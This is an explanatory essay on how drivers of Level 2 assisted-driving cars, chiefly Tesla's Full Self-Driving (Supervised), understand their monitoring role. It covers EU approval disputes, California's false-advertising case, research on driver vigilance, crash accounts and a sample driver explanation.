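The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, asked governments not to extend the approval to the whole EU. According to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026), ETSC argues that drivers are poor monitors and get no special training, and that some fool the wheel sensors and the camera. ETSC wants drivers to keep their hands on the wheel whenever they are responsible for the driving, and would allow hands-free driving only in cars that take over the whole task.

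Volvo's experiments give that demand little support, since holding the wheel made no reliable difference in them. Holding the wheel while the car steers is also different from sharing the steering. ETSC's case is stronger for cities, where Petermeijer reached much the same view because a driver may have too little time to put their hands back on the wheel.

ETSC also objects that the system allowed speeding. Drivers could set a speed up to 50 per cent above the limit, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. When the Belgian group Johanna.be tested the system in Brussels in July, it exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches of 30 km/h road, with an average speed of 44 km/h. The driver's setting may explain much of that, though the car also often displayed the wrong limit. Tesla cut the margin to 10 per cent on 3 November, when it also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. ETSC says any such margin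 breaks Regulation 171. According to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, Sweden's transport administration also wanted the speeding feature removed, and a Finnish official asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h.

ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* says that no public evidence supports RDW's claim of a positive contribution to road safety, and points to the American investigations. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* answers that the American and European versions are not comparable. That point is fair, but it applies equally to Tesla's favourable crash figures from North America. RDW could settle more of the dispute by publishing its test criteria and results, which SicurAUTO.it says are not public.

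The European version monitors drivers more strictly than it did in April. An update that RDW approved in November gives earlier warnings and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Looking away during a manoeuvre now counts as a full violation, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. RDW said it found no negative consequences when it tested the update. ETSC replies that Regulation 171 doesn't allow hands-free driving at such speeds and that Tesla never applied for an exemption from that rule.

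ETSC names Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro as an alternative. The system needs no exemption because Mercedes designed it for amendments to Regulation 171 that apply from January 2027. But ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) says the council had "serious concerns" about those amendments as well. ETSC's preference for Mercedes seems to be based more on an open rule-making process than on what the driver has to do.

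### A vote in Brussels

By late November, eleven more countries had recognised the Dutch approval, but the rules for drivers using the same software vary by country. Italy, the latest to join, requires hands on the wheel at all times, while the Netherlands lets drivers take them off.

On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) said member states might vote on EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted-driving system on 15 December. The Commission's draft agenda lists the item "with possible vote", as Mannes reports in *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting*. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany says it will support approval, but France says it won't authorise the system as it stands. ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected.

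The committee had not voted by early December 2026. If it votes no, RDW must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national approvals based on it would lapse too. If it votes yes, EU law obliges the Commission to have Regulation 171 adapted to Tesla's system, according to SicurAUTO.it. Other carmakers could then offer hands-free driving in towns without asking for an exemption.

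## How should the driver's role be explained to the public?

If hands-free driving spreads to more towns, many more people will have to learn a job that researchers still disagree about. They will learn it from adverts, news articles or dashboard messages, and few will have heard of the vigilance decrement. In 2015, two researchers who doubted that people monitor well tried to explain the problem to general readers. They agreed about most of it, but one called the human's role vital and the other said the task was impossible.

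### Two explanations from 2015

In an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, Lafayette College psychologist Michael Nees worried that people expected cars to drive without human help. Google had removed the steering wheel from some prototypes, and Mercedes was showing cars with backward-facing front seats. Surveys found that people wanted to read, watch films or nap on the road, and a French study found that some saw being able to ride while drunk as a benefit.

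Against this, Nees described a car that the supplier Delphi had sent across the United States. It drove itself 99 per cent of the way, but the engineers on board had to take over a few times, for example when a police car stood on the hard shoulder or a construction zone had unusual lane markings. Any long trip might include such situations. Nees added that even a low failure rate produces many failures across hundreds of millions of vehicles.

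Nees wrote that automation leaves the human "relegated to the role of a monitor", a tedious job to which people are not especially well suited. Yet he ended by asking engineers, researchers and the public to see automated driving as cooperation, with the human in "a vital, active role". These statements are compatible only if the job changes. Nees wanted engineers to change it with displays that use sight, sound and touch, and with automation that regularly hands some control back to the driver. The active role he described is therefore for cars he hoped engineers would build, but an owner of a Level 2 car could easily think it described their current one.

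Stanton (2015), in *Driverless cars are a catch 22*, was more pessimistic. He wrote that once the novelty has worn off, supervising a reliable car will be like watching paint dry. Up to a third of drivers in his simulator studies did not recover from emergencies, and drivers of automated vehicles took on average five times as long to brake in an emergency as manual drivers. He concluded that "we're asking the impossible" by taking control away from drivers while still holding them accountable.

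Stanton's own figures do not support the word "impossible", since at least two-thirds of the drivers recovered. The fivefold delay is also larger than the one in Gold's simulator, where distracted drivers took about twice as long to react as those driving manually. Stanton believed that humans handle emergencies better than automatic systems do, which is close to Nees's reason for keeping the driver, and he wanted a remedy much like Nees's. In his research, drivers were much less likely to think wrongly that the automation was in control when the car gave continuous feedback, like a "chatty co-driver", though some still made this mistake.

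Neither article gives drivers much practical advice. Nees tells readers that the car will need them, but not how to keep watching, when to switch the system off or who is to blame after a crash. Stanton explains who will probably get the blame and why drivers' attention will drift, but admits that "nobody really knows" how to combine email with keeping an eye on the car. Neither author distinguishes cars whose drivers must watch from those whose drivers may look away until prompted, so readers could not tell which warnings apply to their own car.

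Nees was more direct in Inside Science's *Caution* (2018), where he advised people to think of the car's automation as driver assistance and said that automation reliable enough for a nap was far off. That prediction has held up well for private cars. His 2015 view that a human driver was the best answer to flaws in the automation now looks weaker for taxis, because Waymo runs them without a driver.

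### What people hear in a name

Many buyers will never read articles like these, but all of them see the product's name. According to Inside Science, Nees's research found that people tend to associate the word "autopilot" with a higher level of automation than Tesla's system had. Tesla said it had not meant to suggest that its cars drove themselves entirely. Tesla can point out that aircraft with autopilots still carry pilots, but most car buyers have never flown a plane and may not know what the pilot still has to do.

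In 2019 IIHS surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five Level 2 systems, giving them only the names. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33 per cent for any of the others. These were first impressions, which owners may revise after using the car. The results also suggest that a blander name would only partly solve the problem, because up to a third of people thought hands-off driving would be safe with the other systems.

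Liza Dixon, a researcher in human-machine interaction, called this kind of marketing "autonowashing", by analogy with greenwashing. It means making automation sound more capable than it is. DSHR's Blog (2021) gives a simple test, comparing what a company tells regulators with what it tells customers. Tesla told regulators that its systems were Level 2 driver assistance and sold them to the public as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving".

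Salespeople can do the same thing. In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large repeat an account from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who said a Tesla service representative told her that the automated systems were 100 per cent reliable. When liability came up after a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla stressed that Autopilot was still in beta testing. One employee's remark doesn't prove a company policy, but a driver who heard it would have been poorly prepared to monitor the system.

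Drivers pick up the vocabulary too. In June 2024 a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fullerton, California, and its driver said they had been on the phone with "self-drive" mode on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Police did not confirm whether any such system was active.

### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) treated the names as false advertising. The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that the DMV filed its first complaints on 28 July 2022, objecting to both names and to a web page that said owners need only "get in and tell your car where to go". The DMV dates its accusations to November 2023, perhaps because it filed revised ones then. It also objected to the claim that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

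An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found that Tesla had broken state law. The judge wrote that the name "Autopilot" "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California.

On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports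 that by 17 February 2026 Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and so avoided suspension.

Tesla complied but sued to overturn the order and use the old names again. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

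Tesla may be right about the statements but wrong about their effect, because an owner can click past a warning and forget it, while the name keeps coming up in adverts, news reports and conversation. But the DMV's case was about what the names suggested to buyers, so it did not have to show that they had made anyone drive worse. Its view that the names led to dangerous over-reliance remains a plausible claim about behaviour.

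A private lawsuit shows how hard it is to trace customers' beliefs to a particular statement. In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action by customers who said Tesla had deceived them into believing its cars could fully drive themselves. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because nothing proved all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The court did not consider the names or rule that Tesla's claims were accurate.

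In April 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers across the industry to make the limits of their assistance systems clear and to stop exaggerated or false advertising. Tesla had dropped "Full Self-Driving" from the Chinese name of its system the month before.

Both governments were correcting what people believe about the car. Adding "Supervised" to a system's name goes slightly further, because the word refers to the driver's task. But the driver in the Fairfield crash said he had been asleep while using a system with such a name.

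### Knowing the rule and following it

A driver who looks at a phone while the car steers might be doing so for any of these reasons:

- They don't know they have to watch the road.
- They know, but believe the car can handle this particular road.
- They know and mean to watch, but their attention slips.
- They know and decide to take the risk.

An explanation should be enough for drivers who simply don't know what their role is. It may also correct a mistaken belief about the car, if the driver finds it more convincing than their own experience. It can do little to prevent lapses in attention, and a driver who has decided to take the risk may need a lockout more than an explanation.

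Surveys seldom distinguish drivers who misunderstand their role from those who understand it but don't follow it. A 2018 survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver-assistance technology found that some were willing to do other things, look away from the road or rely on the technology instead of driving with ordinary care. The researchers wrote that this "may indicate lack of understanding", but it may equally indicate that these owners understood the rule and looked away anyway.

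In Volvo's test-track experiments, drivers who had learned in a classroom about the exact failure they would face hit the obstacle about as often as drivers who had only read a manual. Lack of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for their crashes.

Many drivers seem not to have applied what they had learned, perhaps because half an hour of nearly perfect automated driving persuaded them more than the lesson did. But the experiments can't show that instruction is useless. Every driver whose car failed to brake had received some, so nobody knows how many would have crashed without it.

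Google had a similar experience when it lent self-driving cars to employees for commuting and filmed what they did. According to the journalist John Markoff, quoted on DSHR's Blog, the cameras recorded employees climbing into the back seat. Google then abandoned the idea of a car that sometimes needs human oversight and designed one without a steering wheel or pedals. Because these people worked for the company, a misleading advert is unlikely to explain their behaviour.

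Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, is more hopeful. "The more you automate, the more you need to educate," he says in MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *The biggest myth about self-driving cars* (2020), and he wants that education to cover where, when and how to use the automation. He also expects drivers to lose skill as they drive less, until the roads are full of novices. This is an opinion, and it combines two needs, teaching people to use the automation and maintaining their driving skill. Lessons and practice can rebuild skill, but a skilled driver may still not be looking when the car goes wrong.

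Explanations probably help most when they are specific. The driver in Warwickshire who switched off Autopilot with a light touch on the wheel was already paying attention, so a general reminder to stay alert would have made no difference. But the driver might have noticed that Autopilot was off if somebody had demonstrated how little force it took to switch it off.

### "Driving", "supervising" and "Level 2"

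"You are driving" is the clearest message about responsibility. It matches the SAE standard, under which the person in a Level 2 car is still the driver, and nobody can read it as permission to sleep. But a person whose hands are in their lap can see that the car is steering, and may dismiss the message as a formality. The message also hides the tasks that driving by hand doesn't involve, such as working out whether the car has detected a row of cones.

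"You are supervising" describes that part better, and Tesla has built it into the product's name. But the word can mislead, because a supervisor in an office delegates work, leaves the room and checks the result later, while a Level 2 driver may have two seconds to respond. Drivers also won't learn from the word that supervising for an hour may be harder than it sounds.

The SAE levels are more precise, and engineers need them, but they have a serious flaw as an explanation for the public. *Unsafe At Any Level*, a 2020 article in Communications of the ACM by the human-automation interaction researchers Canellas and Haga, explains the flaw. Every level's name, from "No Driving Automation" to "Full Driving Automation", describes what the machine does. The person is left with the remaining tasks, and nothing in the scheme guarantees that those tasks form a job anyone can do.

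They ask the reader to imagine an assignment for two people. Only your teammate has the instructions. Your teammate may become unable to go on, and you will have to finish immediately, without notice. If the team fails, it is entirely your fault. Anyone who accepted those terms would watch the teammate anxiously and soon wonder whether working alone would be easier.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because a driver can see the road and knows what a safe journey looks like. The instructions are therefore not wholly secret, although the car's limits often are. Canellas and Haga also note that manufacturers assign the levels by what they intend a feature to do, and that nobody measures them. "Level 2" therefore doesn't tell a buyer how well the car drives or how often it will need help.

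SAE describes the levels as a way to communicate clearly and says they impose no design requirements. Sheridan, who devised the original levels of automation in 1978, has said he never meant them as a prescription for designers. The criticism therefore applies mainly to people who use the levels for other purposes. Canellas and Haga want the American regulator, NHTSA, to consider rethinking the framework altogether, but they do not offer a sentence that a carmaker could put on a dashboard instead. Nees's preferred term, "semi-autonomous", has the weakness they complain of, because it describes the car but not the driver's role.

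### A supervisor who knew better

In autumn 2025, Raffi Krikorian was driving his children through residential streets near San Francisco with Full Self-Driving on when his Tesla hit a concrete wall. He had once run Uber's self-driving car division, where his team trained drivers on when and how to intervene. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) argues that a system's nearly perfect performance makes drivers complacent.

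The driver first used the system on motorways, then tried it on local roads, where it worked well enough that using it became a habit. His hands were on the wheel when, in a turn, it jerked one way and then the other. The car slowed unexpectedly, and he tried to take over. He suffered a concussion, and the children were unhurt.

Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* treats this as close to proof. The site argues that if a man with his expertise can get caught, "the average Tesla owner doesn't stand a chance", and that "Supervised" is a legal shield. Krikorian is more careful about the crash. He remembers it hazily, pieced some of it together from what one of his sons saw, and says he doesn't know enough to claim that the technology caused it. His own turn of the wheel may have contributed. A single crash also provides no evidence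 about the owners who do intervene in time, and the MIT study recorded thousands of successful interventions.

His account is better evidence of what explanations can do. He already knew everything a leaflet could have told him about the rule, the research and the usual ways such systems fail, yet by his own description he still drifted from steering into trusting the system. He had also read Tesla's warning against complacency and did not think he was complacent.

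### When "vital" becomes "guilty"

Krikorian borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who uses it for the human in a failing automated system. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's makers, just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. After Krikorian's own crash, the insurance report had his name on it.

Telling drivers that they are vital is risky because a company's lawyer can use the same claim to argue that the driver failed in a vital role. Nees meant it as a reason to design cars around people. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla said it could only have happened because the driver was not paying attention, despite several warnings. Canellas and Haga answer with an American legal test under which a designer may be liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between such accidents and a precaution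 the designer did not take. They think decades of research on monitoring meet that test. The research shows that lapses are foreseeable, but a court would still have to decide which precaution would have prevented a given crash.

Banks, Shaw and Large find the same habit in investigations, where investigators tend to blame human error and stop if each part of the car worked as designed. In the 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, regulators blamed the driver, whose hands the car had detected on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. One could also ask why the car kept steering for the rest of that time, and what the system's name and marketing had led him to expect. The review adopts the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's principle that a finding of human error should begin an investigation.

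Courts sometimes hold carmakers partly responsible for crashes. In 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay $243 million. Companies can also accept some responsibility in advance. The Chinese carmaker BYD announced in July 2025 that it would pay for damage in crashes involving its self-parking feature, without affecting the owner's insurance record. Parking happens at walking pace, so this promise costs much less than one covering motorways would, but it explains responsibility in a way that a buyer can understand at once.

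### When the warning is too strong

Exaggerating the danger is harmful too. In the 2018 Inside Science article, Greenlee said that drivers in his simulator detected about 80 per cent of hazards at the start and 50 per cent by the end, and concluded that the current technology "isn't safe". Detection did fall, by about 38 per cent, which is more than the "30 per cent fewer" in the press summary. But the visual test was deliberately hard, and whether a car is safe on the road also depends on how often its automation makes a mistake.

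Readers who conclude that "automation is dangerous" may switch off emergency braking along with automatic steering, even though the evidence for emergency braking is good. Nobody seems to have measured how often public warnings have this effect. Telling drivers that monitoring is "impossible" could also do harm, by giving those who use the system anyway a reason not to try. In Volvo's tests, drivers who looked away less and took over earlier were more likely to avoid the obstacle, so trying is worthwhile even if it doesn't always succeed.

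An honest message therefore has to discuss the features separately. It can recommend emergency braking without reservation and describe automatic steering as a convenience that gives the driver a demanding task.

### Lois, aged 93

In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old from San Diego who uses a car with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to run errands and visit her family. "I don't have to wait for someone," she says. In March the company had reposted a video of an 87-year-old trying the system and said it "can give you back your freedom". Musk has said that the system makes mobility safer for older people. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, compares these claims with Tesla's instructions, in which the company tells drivers like Lois to watch the road and warns that no feature can replace an attentive driver.

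Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the older people with the most to gain from such a system are often the least able to supervise it. Slow reactions, poor eyesight or memory problems make a person a worse driver and also a worse backup for the software. He and the other lawyer she quotes earn their living from crash claims, but his reasoning does not depend on that. A University of Iowa study found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. NHTSA is investigating reports that cars using the system ran red lights, so the driver and the software may both be weak at traffic signals.

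Lois's age alone doesn't show that she can't monitor the system. She may have excellent eyesight and quick reactions, and nothing in the report suggests otherwise. The system could also reduce her risk even if she misses some of its errors, provided it makes fewer errors than she would. Tesla's collision figures can't show whether it does, because they aren't broken down by the driver's age.

The comparison also depends on what Lois would do without the automated car. If she would drive herself, we should compare Lois and the software together with Lois alone. But her remark about waiting for someone suggests that a relative or a taxi driver would drive her instead. In that case, a system that turns her from a passenger into a supervising driver might increase the risk on the road, even if it performs better than she would by hand. The added risk might still be worth it to her, because getting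 out of the house also matters.

"Freedom" describes what Lois gains from the car but leaves out what she has to do in it. A short rule would fix most of this problem: anyone who could not safely drive a stretch of road by hand should not supervise a Level 2 car on it, because the driver may have to take over the whole task at once. The rule would reduce sales to some of the people the videos seem to be aimed at, but only a car that needs no supervisor could carry them safely.

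### A sample explanation

The explanation below is for a Level 2 car and would be wrong for one that lets the driver look away. Nobody has tested whether it changes behaviour. Its most useful line may be the advice not to wait for the car to react, because many of Volvo's drivers did wait and then hit something they were looking at.

> This car can steer, accelerate and brake, but you are still the driver. It may make a mistake without warning, even on a road it has handled well before. Drivers often catch these mistakes, but not always. Watching for them is hard, and your attention can fade without your noticing, even if you know the risks. Keep your eyes on the road, and do not wait to see whether the car will react. If in doubt, take over early. Use the system only where you could safely drive yourself. If you keep looking away, switch it off. If you are sleepy, stop and rest. Keep automatic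 emergency braking on. If you crash, the manufacturer may share the blame, but that will not protect you from being hurt.
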